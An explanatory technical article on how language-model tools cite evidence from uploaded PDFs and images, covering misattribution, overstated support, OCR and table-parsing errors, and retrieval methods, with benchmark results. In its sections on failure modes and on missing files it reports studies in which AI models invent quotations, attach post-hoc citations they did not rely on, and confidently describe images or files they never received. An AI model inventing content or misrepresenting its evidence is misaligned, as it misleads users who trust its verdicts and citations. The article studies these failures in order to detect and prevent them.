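# Using uploaded PDFs and images as evidence for claims assessed by language models: retrieval, misattribution and checking

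## What an evidence link asserts and where it can fail

Many programs built on large language models let a user upload PDFs or images and ask whether the files support a statement, called the claim. The model returns a verdict with one or more passages from the files, offered as evidence for or against the claim. A passage can be a sentence, a paragraph, a table, a figure or a region of an image. An evidence link is the recorded connection between a claim and a passage, including the file, the page and the position on the page.

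Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a reader cannot tell from the wording whether a claim is correct. A good link lets the reader check the claim against one paragraph instead of searching the whole file. A bad link can do harm, because people tend to treat the presence of a citation as proof. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this habit as a reason for studying whether quotations support the statements they accompany.

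Products let users check citations in much the same way. In NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, someone who has uploaded sources can hover over a citation to see the quoted text, or select it to jump to the quotation in its context, according to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*. Adobe's AI Assistant opens the source file with the relevant content highlighted, and Adobe's *Review citations and source content* leaves the reader to decide whether the source supports the response. *Peerify* (2026) applies the idea to scientific peer review. It gives a verdict on each of the reviewers' claims about a manuscript, along with the passages the model worked from, so that the person overseeing the reviews can confirm or overturn the verdict without reading the paper from the start.

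### From upload to verdict

Six steps lie between the upload and the reader's decision.

1. Software reads the files. A PDF often contains a text layer, which is machine-readable text that can differ from what the page shows. For scans and photographs, optical character recognition (OCR) converts the image of the text into characters. A layout parser divides each page into blocks such as paragraphs and tables and records where they lie.
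2. The system searches the files for passages that may bear on the claim. This is retrieval.
3. It narrows each candidate to an exact quotation or region and records the position.
4. A model compares the passage with the claim and gives a verdict, commonly one of four: fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted.
5. The system tests its own output. A verbatim check compares strings to find out whether the quoted words occur in the cited source. A checker, which may be a second model or a fixed rule, tests whether the passage supports the claim.
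6. A person opens the link and judges the result.

Real systems merge or skip some of these steps. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) uses the term "generative citation" for one model writing the answer and its citations in a single pass, and developers need not add a check afterwards. Errors in one step can also carry over into later ones. If OCR misreads a digit, a later verbatim check against the same OCR text will pass the wrong number.

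### Four assertions in one link

In an invented example, a user uploads a test report on a water filter and asks about the claim "The filter removes 95% of lead from household water". The system returns one sentence from the report: "In bench tests at pH 7, the filter removed up to 95% of dissolved lead."

To rely on this link, the reader has to accept that the sentence is in the report, that it is on the page the link gives, and that it is enough to support the whole claim. Where the system presents its links as reasons, the reader also has to accept that the model reached its verdict because of this sentence. Any of these can be false while the others are true, but a reader in a hurry would probably move on after seeing that the number and subject match.

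The cited passage may not exist in the source. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article for this reason. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), a reporter wanted verbatim quotes from an engineer's blog post. The reporter pasted text into ChatGPT to find out why another tool had failed on it and got a paraphrase, which the article printed as the engineer's own words. The original post was available throughout, but the reporter admitted not having compared the paraphrase with it.

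Lawyers encounter false quotations attributed to real cases, which are harder to spot. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces an error from a court filing that correctly references *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* but quotes a sentence about a "nondelegable" duty that appears nowhere in the opinion. A reader would have to search the opinion for the sentence to find the error, because the case itself is real. How often models invent or alter quotations depends heavily on the model. Zhang and colleagues instructed fourteen models to answer clinical questions with quotations copied exactly from medical guidelines. They found that 100% of the quotations from Claude Opus 5 passed a verbatim check that allowed for ellipses and small formatting differences, compared with 69.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

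A genuine passage can still carry the wrong address. Misattribution means citing the wrong file, page or region for a claim, even when the claim is true or another passage supports it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, put 1,897 questions to 20 models about PDFs that averaged about 40 pages, and required each answer to come with a box marking the evidence on the page. Their strictest score gives credit only when the answer and the box are both right. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 76.0 out of 100, and the best model with openly available weights reached 22.5. Poor reading comprehension does not explain the low scores. Qwen3.6-Plus earned 85.9 for its answers alone, nearly level with Gemini's 86.1, and 17.5 once the box counted as well. (The answer score allows part marks and the strict score does not, so the two are not exactly comparable, but a gap of that size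 is no artefact of marking.)

Models are also weak at detecting this kind of error when someone else has made it. Verma took citations from court opinions and changed only the page number. The fourteen model configurations tested flagged between 37% and 61% of the altered citations. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, they flagged at least 93%. Another page of the same case tends to discuss something similar, and the models treated the shared topic as support.

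A passage can be real and correctly located but support only part of the claim. Presenting it as if it established the whole claim is called overstated support, and in the clinical study this was by far the most common fault among the stronger models. Claude Opus 5 attached a verified quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but a second language model, whose verdicts the researchers had validated against human ones, judged that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Nearly all the rest had partial support. When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that the model had already read, they found quotations that raised the fully supported share to 85.1%. The model therefore mostly had grounds for what it wrote but quoted too little of them, and a reader who sees only the quotation cannot tell whether better grounds existed.

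The remaining assertion concerns reliance, or how much the verdict depended on the cited passage. A model can reach a verdict from its training and then find a passage that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization and reports that up to 57% of citations lacked genuine reliance on the source.

These faults should be distinguished because they need different repairs. In *AtomCite*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 pairs of a claim and a cited page, in proportions meant to match the errors that models make in ordinary use. Of these, 402 cited the wrong page, 127 had only partial support, 92 contained a fabricated claim, 61 contained an altered value and 318 were sound. Their correction system judges each citation by the cited page alone. If that page doesn't support the claim but a neighbouring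 page does, the system moves the link to the neighbouring page. If neither does, it deletes the claim. Deleting a claim makes no sense when it comes from the user, so the equivalent is to change the verdict.

A correct verdict can also have a defective evidence link, which scoring the answer alone would miss. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish response failure, where the answer is wrong and no citation could support it, from citation failure, where the answer is right but the cited evidence is incomplete. Their example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model that gives the right date but cites only the second document omits the evidence that Kinshasa is the capital. Among the questions it answered correctly, GPT-5.2 cited all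 the evidence when a single document was enough, but it cited an average of 87.0% of the necessary documents on a set of questions that needed a chain of two to four facts.

### Supported by the file and true

A verdict of "fully supported" describes only how the claim relates to the uploaded files. If the invented report had contained the claim about household water word for word, the link would be flawless, but the filter might still be useless. The laboratory could have made a mistake, or the manufacturer could have written the report. Similarly, "not supported" means that the system found nothing adequate in these files, and the claim may still be true.

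Most later work follows the standard that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s* is "attributable to identified sources" when the system supplies some part *P* of a body of documents and an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The listener may do some reasoning. For example, a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968 is enough to support the statement that he was 25 when the album came out. But the passage must support the whole statement, and misleading wording or missing context counts as a failure. The statement must also make sense on its own. Nobody can judge "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and what time the statement refers to. Rashkin and colleagues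 deliberately left the question of whether the source is right to separate measures of source quality.

A quoted source can support an answer that is false. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, tested their system GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Human raters marked this answer as plausible and supported, although it is untrue. Over the whole set, raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% counted as truthful and informative.

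Part of the cause is that the system must always quote something. Menick and colleagues point out that if no document states that Red Bull does not make wings grow, the system has nothing to quote for the true answer. The problem is likely to be worse with a few uploaded files than with the whole web, because a small collection is less likely to contain a document that corrects the others.

### Where the approach came from

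GopherCite was an early attempt to train a model to produce evidence along with its answers. It drew on web search results or on a single document from the user, which makes it a direct predecessor of today's upload tools. A special syntax marked where a quotation began, and from that point the software restricted the model to word sequences that occur in the source, so it could not misquote. The DeepMind team relied on human raters to judge whether the evidence supported the answer. Raters compared pairs of answers and marked whether the evidence was sufficient, and the team trained the model on those judgements. Raters found 80% of its answers plausible and supported on a selection of factual questions, and 67% on questions that called for explanations. When the system could decline the third of questions on which it scored its own answers lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

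Human raters are slow and expensive. In 2023 Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, the first benchmark to score citations automatically. It uses a natural language inference model, a program that decides whether one text entails another. Write φ(*P*, *s*) = 1 if passage *P* entails statement *s*, and 0 if it does not. ALCE then computes two scores:

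- Citation recall is 1 for a statement if it has at least one citation and all its cited passages, joined together, entail it.
- Citation precision is 1 for a citation if the statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation *c* is irrelevant when φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and the other cited passages still entail *s* without it.

Citation recall is all or nothing, so a passage that supports most of a statement scores the same as one on a different subject. With the models of the time, ChatGPT and GPT-4, about half the answers to explanatory questions lacked complete support. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% when it read the passages first and wrote its answer from them. When it answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each statement, recall fell to 26.7%, although the answers were almost as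 accurate. Claims that exist before anyone looks for evidence carry the same risk, because a search for text that resembles a finished sentence can easily return a passage that does not prove it.

The order of writing and searching is also how the field now classifies its methods. In a survey of 134 papers for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, first separate parametric approaches, which depend on what a model learned in training, from non-parametric ones, which bring in outside sources. They divide the second group, much the larger, by when the evidence arrives:

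| Approach | When the evidence arrives | Share of non-parametric work |
|---|---|---|
| Post-retrieval | The system searches first, then writes | 58% |
| In-context | The user supplies the evidence in the prompt | 20% |
| Post-generation | The system writes first, then searches for support | 18% |
| In-generation | The model decides while writing when to search | 4% |

By this definition, uploaded files belong under "in-context", which involves no retrieval. But when the files are too long to give to the model whole, the system has to search them, and it then has the same problems as post-retrieval work. When a user arrives with a finished claim, the system has to find support for a sentence that already exists, much as a post-generation method does.

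Most of what the field has learned comes from plain text. Schreieder and colleagues found that 96% of the studies they reviewed used text as evidence, usually whole documents or paragraphs, while few used tables or images. Their literature search ended in February 2025, before *CiteVQA* and *AtomCite* tested citations against the pages of PDFs and scans.

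## Reading PDFs and images without losing text or location

A PDF lists which characters to draw at which coordinates, but it doesn't have to record where a paragraph ends, which column comes first or which heading a number falls under. A scan or photograph holds only pixels. Software therefore has to reconstruct the text before a system can search or quote it.

### Three ways into a file

Extracting the text layer takes the least computation. A PDF exported from a word processor already contains the characters, so software can copy them, with their coordinates, without recognising shapes. This is normally the best source for quotations and numbers. It loses anything shown by drawing or position, such as the grid of a table, a line through a deleted word or the bars of a chart. The characters may also come out in the order a program wrote them, which can differ from reading order. The text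 layer itself may be wrong because a scanner added it with poor OCR, a faulty character map in a font turned the text of a normal-looking page into gibberish, or a sender altered it on purpose.

The second method is OCR. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) distinguishes two designs among current systems. Multi-stage systems find the blocks on a page and then read each one, while end-to-end systems turn the whole image into marked-up text in a single pass. A citation that relies on a layout parser's blocks cannot point to anything smaller than a block. OCR recognises every character from the image, so it can misread a digit that was correct in the text layer. It also often drops formatting.

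The remaining option is to give page images to a general vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, and have it judge the claim directly. The model then at least has access to charts, stamps and crossed-out words. But there is no extracted text to check quotations against, the model itself has to report where its evidence appears, and small print can become illegible when the software shrinks a page to fit the model's input.

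In at least one careful comparison, page images alone also led to less accurate answers than text. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) used OCR text to find the relevant pages of difficult business documents, then had GPT-5 answer questions from either that text or images of the same pages. Average accuracy was 73.5% with the text and 52.9% with the images. The main exception was documents in which visual styling carried meaning. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and newer models read pages better, so the gap may well have narrowed.

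The system should choose a reading method for each page, because one PDF often combines exported pages with a scanned appendix. Where a page has a reliable text layer, the system should take quotations and numbers from it and keep the page image for tables and figures. Scanned pages need OCR. Charts, photographs and documents with handwritten or struck-out changes need a vision-language model in addition to OCR, with the OCR text kept for searching and for locating passages on the page. Running two methods on the same page takes more processing, but their disagreements show a person which numbers to check.

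### How a misreading becomes a wrong link

The most common parsing error on pages with columns is the wrong reading order. Suppose one column of a test report ends with a paragraph about filter A, and a paragraph about filter B at the top of the next column continues with "It failed after 60 days." If the parser puts a block of text in the wrong place, that sentence can end up directly after the paragraph on filter A. A system assessing the claim "Filter A failed after 60 days" would then have a genuine sentence, on the right page and with every character correct, that appears to prove the claim.

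Parsing can fail in a similar way with footnotes. For example, the main text might give 95% lead removal, while a footnote limits the figure to new cartridges. If the parser separates the note from its marker, the passage looks stronger than it is, which produces overstated support. The marker can also merge with the number beside it, turning 95 with a superscript 2 into 952.

A minus sign lost in extraction turns a loss into a profit, and a lost decimal point turns 0.5 mg into 05 or 5 mg. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* reproduces similarly small errors from actual systems. GLM-OCR changed the total on a shipping document from USD 426,370.00 to USD 420,370.00, although it copied the same amount in words correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro read a clearly legible revenue growth of +11% as 112% on an unevenly lit picture of a hotel dashboard, but read it correctly on two other versions of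 the same page. If a user claimed that revenue had grown by 112%, the system could cite the right file and the right part of the page, and a verbatim check against the extracted text would pass.

Units often appear only once, in a column heading or a line such as "in thousands" above the table. If a system receives only the cell "1,240", it cannot determine whether the value is 1,240 or 1.24 million, and it may accept a claim that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

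When a chart has no caption, a text extractor may return axis labels and a few numbers, but not which bar belongs to which label. Panels of figures have the same problem. On a page with environmental, social and governance scores, Logics-Parsing-v2 omitted the label "Social" and its 25% weight but kept the neighbouring labels and all three scores. This left one score without a label, and a model reading the output could easily assign it to a neighbouring label.

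Poor photographs tend to cause omissions, which are harder to notice than garbled words. When the parser MinerU2.5-Pro read a creased menu photographed at an angle, it transcribed one dish as Jerusalem artichoke and truffle, omitting hazelnut, which it had read correctly on a clean copy. The incomplete line would look like good evidence that the dish contains no nuts.

The choice of software matters a great deal for reading handwriting. In tests by Sun and colleagues, ten systems, mostly from 2025, scored between 57.3 and 98.4 out of 100 on handwritten documents. Missed handwriting is dangerous for claim checking when it corrects the printed text. If someone has written a new dosage in the margin and the parser skips it, the system will quote the old dosage accurately and cite the right line.

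Struck-out text is the clearest case in which OCR can get every character right and the meaning wrong. Sun and colleagues show a contract in which the parties crossed out a 90-day delivery deadline and a $5,000 daily penalty and replaced them with 60 days and $2,000. OCR copied every word but omitted the strikethrough lines, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model that read this attributed the confusion to "drafting errors" in the contract. Another model might have given the deadline as 90 days.

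### A table that loses its header

Errors in reading tables can pass every simple check, so a worked example is useful. In this invented annual report, one table runs over a page break. Its column headings appear only on page 14, and the newest year comes first.

| Page | Item | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Filters sold | 88,400 | 81,700 |
| 14 | Cartridges sold | 203,000 | 176,500 |
| 15 | Warranty returns | 1,240 | 1,910 |

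The parser treats page 15 as a new table and returns the line "Warranty returns 1,240 1,910" with no years. A user asks the model to check the claim "Warranty returns rose to 1,910 in 2025." Many tables run from the older year to the newer, so the model assigns 1,240 to 2024 and 1,910 to 2025. It answers "fully supported" and cites the line. The quotation, page and row are all correct, but this table lists 2025 first. Returns fell from 1,910 to 1,240, so the correct verdict is "contradicted".

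To prevent this, the software should label each value with its heading before storing the row, as in "Warranty returns; 2025: 1,240; 2024: 1,910". It should also treat the header on page 14 as part of the evidence, so that the link highlights both the header and the row. If it cannot find a header, it should mark the table as incomplete and withhold any verdict that depends on the year.

Tables can be damaged even without a page break. In another case from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, HunyuanOCR dropped a $3,845.00 cell from the total row of a medical bill and stretched the label beside it from five columns to six. A missing cell can also shift values under the wrong heading when nothing fixes the column positions.

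### How accurate the readers are

Most developers of parsers report scores on OmniDocBench. According to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), version 1.6 of this benchmark has 1,651 PDF pages of ten document types, including a new set of structurally complex pages. It measures text by edit distance, which is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Tables receive a score for how closely their structure and contents match the original, and formulas for how closely their characters match. The overall score is

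Overall = (100 × (1 − text edit distance) + formula score + table score) / 3.

The best systems now have almost the same scores on OmniDocBench. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives 96.87 for TeleOCR, 96.83 for Xiaomi's own system and 96.58 for OvisOCR2. On Wild-OmniDocBench, a harder related benchmark, it gives 85.08 for GLM-OCR and 77.10 for Logics-Parsing-v2. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) warns against comparing scores from different releases of OmniDocBench, because both the pages and the reference answers have changed.

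A high overall score is weak evidence that a particular number is safe to cite. One wrong digit on a page of 3,000 characters lowers the text score from 100 to about 99.97. Reading order has a separate score that does not count toward the overall one, so a parser can scramble the columns without dropping in the ranking.

PureDocBench, the benchmark introduced in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, uses the same formula and gives less encouraging results. Language models generated its 1,475 pages of invoices, medical records, contracts and similar documents as web code, so the researchers could check the reference text and tables against that code. Each page has a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a "real" version, for which people photographed printouts, photocopies and screens or passed screenshots through social media compression. Since the content stays the same,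 any difference in scores between the versions comes from image quality.

The researchers tested 58 systems released up to September 2026. The best average over the three versions was 79.69, the mean was 63.84, and 41 systems scored below 70. Relative to clean pages, the real versions cost an average of 11.61 points. General vision-language models lost less (9.30 points) than multi-stage OCR specialists (14.23), which changes the order of the leaders:

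| System | Type | Clean pages | Real captures | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | OCR specialist | 87.16 | 69.08 | 18.08 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | General model | 83.04 | 74.99 | 8.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General model | 82.99 | 75.27 | 7.72 |
| OvisOCR2 | OCR specialist | 81.53 | 66.49 | 15.04 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General model | 79.97 | 75.73 | 4.24 |

TeleOCR scores almost ten points lower on PureDocBench's clean pages than on OmniDocBench. The new pages may be harder, or developers may have tuned their parsers to the older benchmark, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. PureDocBench contains little handwriting and few historical documents. Reviewers also found 83 of its real captures very difficult to read, although leaving them out hardly changed the rankings. PureDocBench is still a better guide than OmniDocBench for someone who expects phone photographs.

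The software with the highest overall score is not the best choice for every document. GLM-5.3-Flash had the highest score for tables, 87.4, but scored only 60.4 for reading order, compared with 75.1 for TeleOCR. A developer handling financial statements and one handling two-column journals could reasonably pick different software.

Another type of benchmark is closer to what claim checking needs. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* describes olmOCR-Bench as a set of small tests that a parser either passes or fails. A developer can build similar tests by picking fifty numbers from a sample of real uploads and checking whether the parser preserves each one with its sign, unit, row label and column heading.

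### What reading errors do to the answers

Researchers measure how parsing errors affect later steps by changing only the text that the rest of the system receives. *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) introduced OHRBench to do this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from passages that a search has found. The benchmark asks questions about documents from seven domains and separates semantic noise, where the extracted content is wrong, from formatting noise, where only the markup differs. Semantic noise consistently harmed results, while the effect of formatting noise depended on the search method and the language model.

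Sun and colleagues built a more demanding test, InduOCRBench. From 10,000 documents across twelve industries, they selected 570 (3,402 pages) to represent eleven kinds of difficulty. They ran the output of ten OCR systems through one search and answering system. A language model scored the answers and judged how much of the necessary evidence the search had found. For comparison, they also ran the search and answering system on transcriptions that human annotators had checked, including table structure and visual styling. With these transcriptions, GPT-5's average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 89.8%.

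The figures below show where the loss occurs for PaddleOCR-VL, the strongest of the ten parsers. Each figure is the difference from the corrected transcription, in percentage points.

| Document type | Change in evidence found | Change in answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several columns | −19.6 | −32.0 |
| Tables across pages | −11.1 | −22.0 |
| Meaning in visual styling | −10.6 | −41.2 |

On very long and very wide pages, both measures fell by about 20 to 22 points, so most of the harm came from failing to find the passage. In documents with meaningful styling, the search still found most of the evidence, but the answers were wrong far more often because the passages no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. A developer who monitored only the search would see a modest decline and miss the much larger drop in correct answers.

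Misread characters did less harm when the structure of the page survived. On watermarked documents, the ten systems averaged 80.5 for OCR accuracy, but answer accuracy was 90.2%, because a language model can often guess a damaged word from the words around it. It has no such context for an isolated number in a table. The overall pattern held when Sun and colleagues replaced the search method, and dividing the text into passages differently barely changed the average loss (16.7 points instead of 16.2). They chose these documents for their difficulty, so losses on ordinary exported PDFs should be smaller.

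### Files the model never received

Sometimes a model receives only part of a file, or none of it, because the upload failed, a text extractor returned an empty string for a scanned PDF, or a program cut a long file off at a length limit. If nothing reports the failure, the model may describe the file anyway.

OpenAI tested whether its models would answer questions about missing images by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) partly explains the difference. During training, OpenAI removed important content from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task.

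This improvement did not carry over to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, when prompts contained strict output requirements such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2 answered questions about a missing image without admitting it was missing 88.8% of the time, compared with about 34% for GPT-5.1. With more lenient requirements, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 54%. OpenAI concluded that the model was prioritizing the format instruction over admitting that it had no image.

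Claim-checking software usually requires a model to choose one verdict from a fixed list and give a quotation to go with it. The list needs an entry such as "file missing or unreadable". Otherwise, a model that can't read the file has to invent a verdict to follow the instruction.

Other companies' models do this too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images from 20 subject areas without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions of the kind common in automated testing raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. The invented details included licence plates and diagnoses. A correct answer doesn't prove that a model received the image, because four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six established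 benchmarks with the images removed.

Later Claude models invent content less often when an input is missing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. The model avoided inventing content in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a further drop in invented inputs. However, Mythos Preview still failed in about one case in sixteen, and OpenAI's results show that a newer model can be worse. The software around the model should therefore detect a missing file before the model writes about it.

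*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's response to an image and question with its response to the question alone, because a single answer does not reveal whether the model received the image. Developers can test their upload process the same way, by running a sample of claims with and without the file. If the model gives the same detailed answers both times, the file may not be reaching the model.

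Partial failure may be more dangerous, because the model has real text to quote. If the software drops the last twenty pages of a sixty-page contract, the model will judge a claim about a clause on page 52 "not supported", which is accurate for the forty pages it received.

### What to store with each passage

Each passage needs a location record, created when the software reads the file. A record added later depends on searching for the words again, and a phrase or number may occur many times. For the row on warranty returns, the record could look like this:

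| Field | Example | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | SHA-256 hash of the uploaded file | Citing another version of the report with the same file name |
| Page | 15th page of the file; printed number 14 | Opening the wrong page because the cover has no number |
| Region | Box around the row, and box around the header on the previous page | Showing the figures without their years |
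| Character positions | 48,210 to 48,238 in the stored text | Highlighting the same figure elsewhere |
| Extraction method | OCR, with program name and version | Treating a machine reading as the original text |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file will in practice produce a different one. A region's coordinates also need the page size, the rotation and the corner the software measures from. PDF coordinates normally start at the bottom left and those in most image software at the top left, so a program that confuses the two will highlight a box at the wrong height. Character positions are useful only if the system keeps the exact text it extracted, because a new version of the parser may add or remove a space and shift everything after it.

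The software can use the same record to check that every page was read. It counts the pages in the original file with a tool separate from the parser, then marks each page as "text extracted", "blank" or "failed". An empty result is acceptable only if the page image is also blank. A page full of ink that yields only ten characters should go to OCR, and if OCR also returns almost nothing, the software marks the page as "failed".

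Pages can also disappear between the parser and the model. For text, the software can confirm that the final prompt contains the beginning and end of every page it meant to send. For images, it can stamp a different random code in the corner of a copy of each page and ask the model to return the codes. The model can't guess the code for a page it never received. A correct code shows only that the page arrived and that the model could read that corner, so the numbers on the page still need their own checks.

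If the system cannot read a page, it should list that page beside the verdict. For example, it should replace "not supported" with "not found in pages 1–40; pages 41–60 could not be read", so the user knows which pages to check.

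## Finding the passages that bear on a claim

To search the uploaded files, the system usually splits the claim into parts, writes queries for each part, runs the search, reranks the results and decides whether any passage is good enough to show the model. Mistakes in these steps are hard to catch later because the model judges the claim using only the passages it receives and cannot detect that a better one was missed.

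### Splitting the claim

The hypothetical claim "The filter removes 95% of lead from household water" has three parts, and a test report may cover each in a different place.

| Part | Query | Likely place |
|---|---|---|
| The filter removes lead | Does the filter reduce lead in water? | Summary |
| It removes 95% of the lead | What was the lead concentration before and after filtration? | Results table |
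| It does so in household water | What water did the laboratory use for the lead tests? | Methods |

A search using the whole claim as the query would probably return the sentence about bench tests at pH 7, because that sentence also mentions the filter, lead and 95%. It could easily miss the methods section, which describes the test water without giving a percentage.

Each part of a split claim has to make sense alone, so the system should replace "it" with the name of the filter and carry over any date, unit or condition. Splitting too finely can separate a number from the thing it measures. If the parts were "removes lead" and "removes 95%", a sentence about removing lead and another about removing 95% of chlorine would support both parts without showing that the filter removes 95% of lead. The system should therefore keep the number and the thing it measures in the same part. It should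 also run one search with the whole claim and judge the whole claim at the end.

Some evidence suggests that splitting a question before searching helps. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared a search system with a wiki that a language model had compiled from the same 24 research papers. The wiki did much better on four questions that required connecting several papers, but splitting each question before searching closed about 94% of the gap. Four questions is a tiny sample, and language models scored the answers. Citations in the answers from split searches were also supported less often, according to an automated scorer that agreed with human annotators on only 65 to 69 of 100 claims.

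### The arithmetic of compound claims

Suppose a claim has three parts, and a search has a 90% chance of finding the evidence for each. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding evidence for all three parts is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With five parts, it is 59%. To find evidence for all three parts 90% of the time, the search would need a success rate of about 96.5% on each.

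The parts of a real claim are rarely independent. If one paragraph covers all three, the search finds or misses them together, and the chance of finding all three stays at 90%. If the search never misses more than one part at a time, the chance falls to 70%.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, measured the same effect on questions that needed between one and four facts. For each question they counted how many of the necessary passages appeared among the first ten results, and whether all of them did. These are the results for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a widely used search model:

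| Collection | Necessary passages found | Questions with all of them found |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 93% | 86% |
| Patents | 82% | 61% |
| US company reports | 68% | 43% |
| US legal code | 61% | 37% |

For questions that needed four facts, a strong search model found all four 66.4% of the time on Wikipedia but only 8.5% on company reports. GPT-5 wrote the questions to combine separate facts, so many ordinary claims will be easier. The figures are still a reason to store the search results for each part of a claim separately. If the system pools them, two well-supported parts can hide the fact that the search found nothing for a third.

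### Four ways to search

BM25 is a formula for matching words. It adds up a score for every query word *t* that occurs in a passage:

score = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f*(*t*) × (*k* + 1) / (*f*(*t*) + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *L*avg)).

*f*(*t*) is the number of times the word *t* occurs in the passage, and IDF(*t*) is a weight that is higher for words that are rare in the files. *L* is the length of the passage and *L*avg is the average passage length. The constant *k* limits how much repetition raises the score, and *b* sets how strongly the score is corrected for length. BM25 is fast and works well for names, part numbers and unusual terms. It misses passages that don't contain the query's words, so a query for "lead" will not match a table that uses only the symbol Pb, or a scan in which OCR has turned "lead" into "1ead".

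Vector search uses a model to convert each passage and query into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The system treats these lists as vectors and ranks passages by how closely their direction matches the query's. This can match "lead" with "Pb" or "heavy metals". But it is poor at detecting small, important differences between otherwise similar sentences, such as 95% and 59%, or "removed" and "did not remove". A long passage's list also has to represent several topics, so a single relevant sentence can have little effect on the passage's ranking.

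Page-image search skips text extraction. Models of the ColPali family divide the image of a page into small patches and compute a vector for each patch, as well as one for each word or word fragment in the query. The score of a page is

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (*q*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ),

which means that each query vector *q*ᵢ counts only its best match among the patch vectors *d*ⱼ. The method can find charts and tables that a text extractor has damaged. It returns a whole page, however, so the system still has to find the right line and get a quotation from somewhere else.

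The fourth method gives a language model a list of short section summaries and asks it to choose which sections to read. The model can use knowledge that similarity scores do not contain, such as the fact that a report normally describes its test water under "Methods". But it cannot choose a section for a detail missing from the summary, and two-line summaries usually omit footnotes and exceptions.

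### How the methods compare

Zhang and colleagues tested three of these methods before their study of clinical quotations. They used 222 questions, each written from one section of a medical guideline, and counted a hit when a search returned that exact section. For the selection method, GPT-4o mini had written a summary of about 250 characters for each section.

| Method | Sections returned | Hit rate |
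|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 5 | 72.5% |
| BM25 | 10 | 80.6% |
| Vector search | 5 | 79.7% |
| Vector search | 10 | 89.2% |
| Selection by GLM-4.7-Flash | 3.3 on average | 70.7% |
| Selection by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 on average | 86.5% |
| Selection by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.2 on average | 91.9% |
| Selection by Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.9 on average | 93.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did better with four sections than vector search did with ten, and the inexpensive DeepSeek model was close behind. But the test suited this method, because guidelines have clear headings and each question concerned the topic of its section, which is what a summary describes. The vector search was also a fairly weak baseline, since it used a small embedding model from 2024 and encoded up to 24,000 characters in one vector. I expect shorter passages and a newer model to narrow the gap.

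All these rates are conservative, because a search that returned an equally good passage from another section still counted as a miss. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) identifies this as a general fault in tests that accept only one location, since long documents often repeat the same fact.

The best evidence on page images comes from *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26,000 pages from ten collections, including financial, pharmaceutical and industrial documents. People marked the relevant pages for each of its 3,099 queries. The scores below are out of 100 and are higher when relevant pages appear near the top of the first ten results.

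| What the system searches | Model | Score | Score after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, by matching words | BM25 | 20.3 | |
| Text, by vectors | Jina-v4 | 50.4 | 63.6 |
| Page images | ColPali | 43.1 | |
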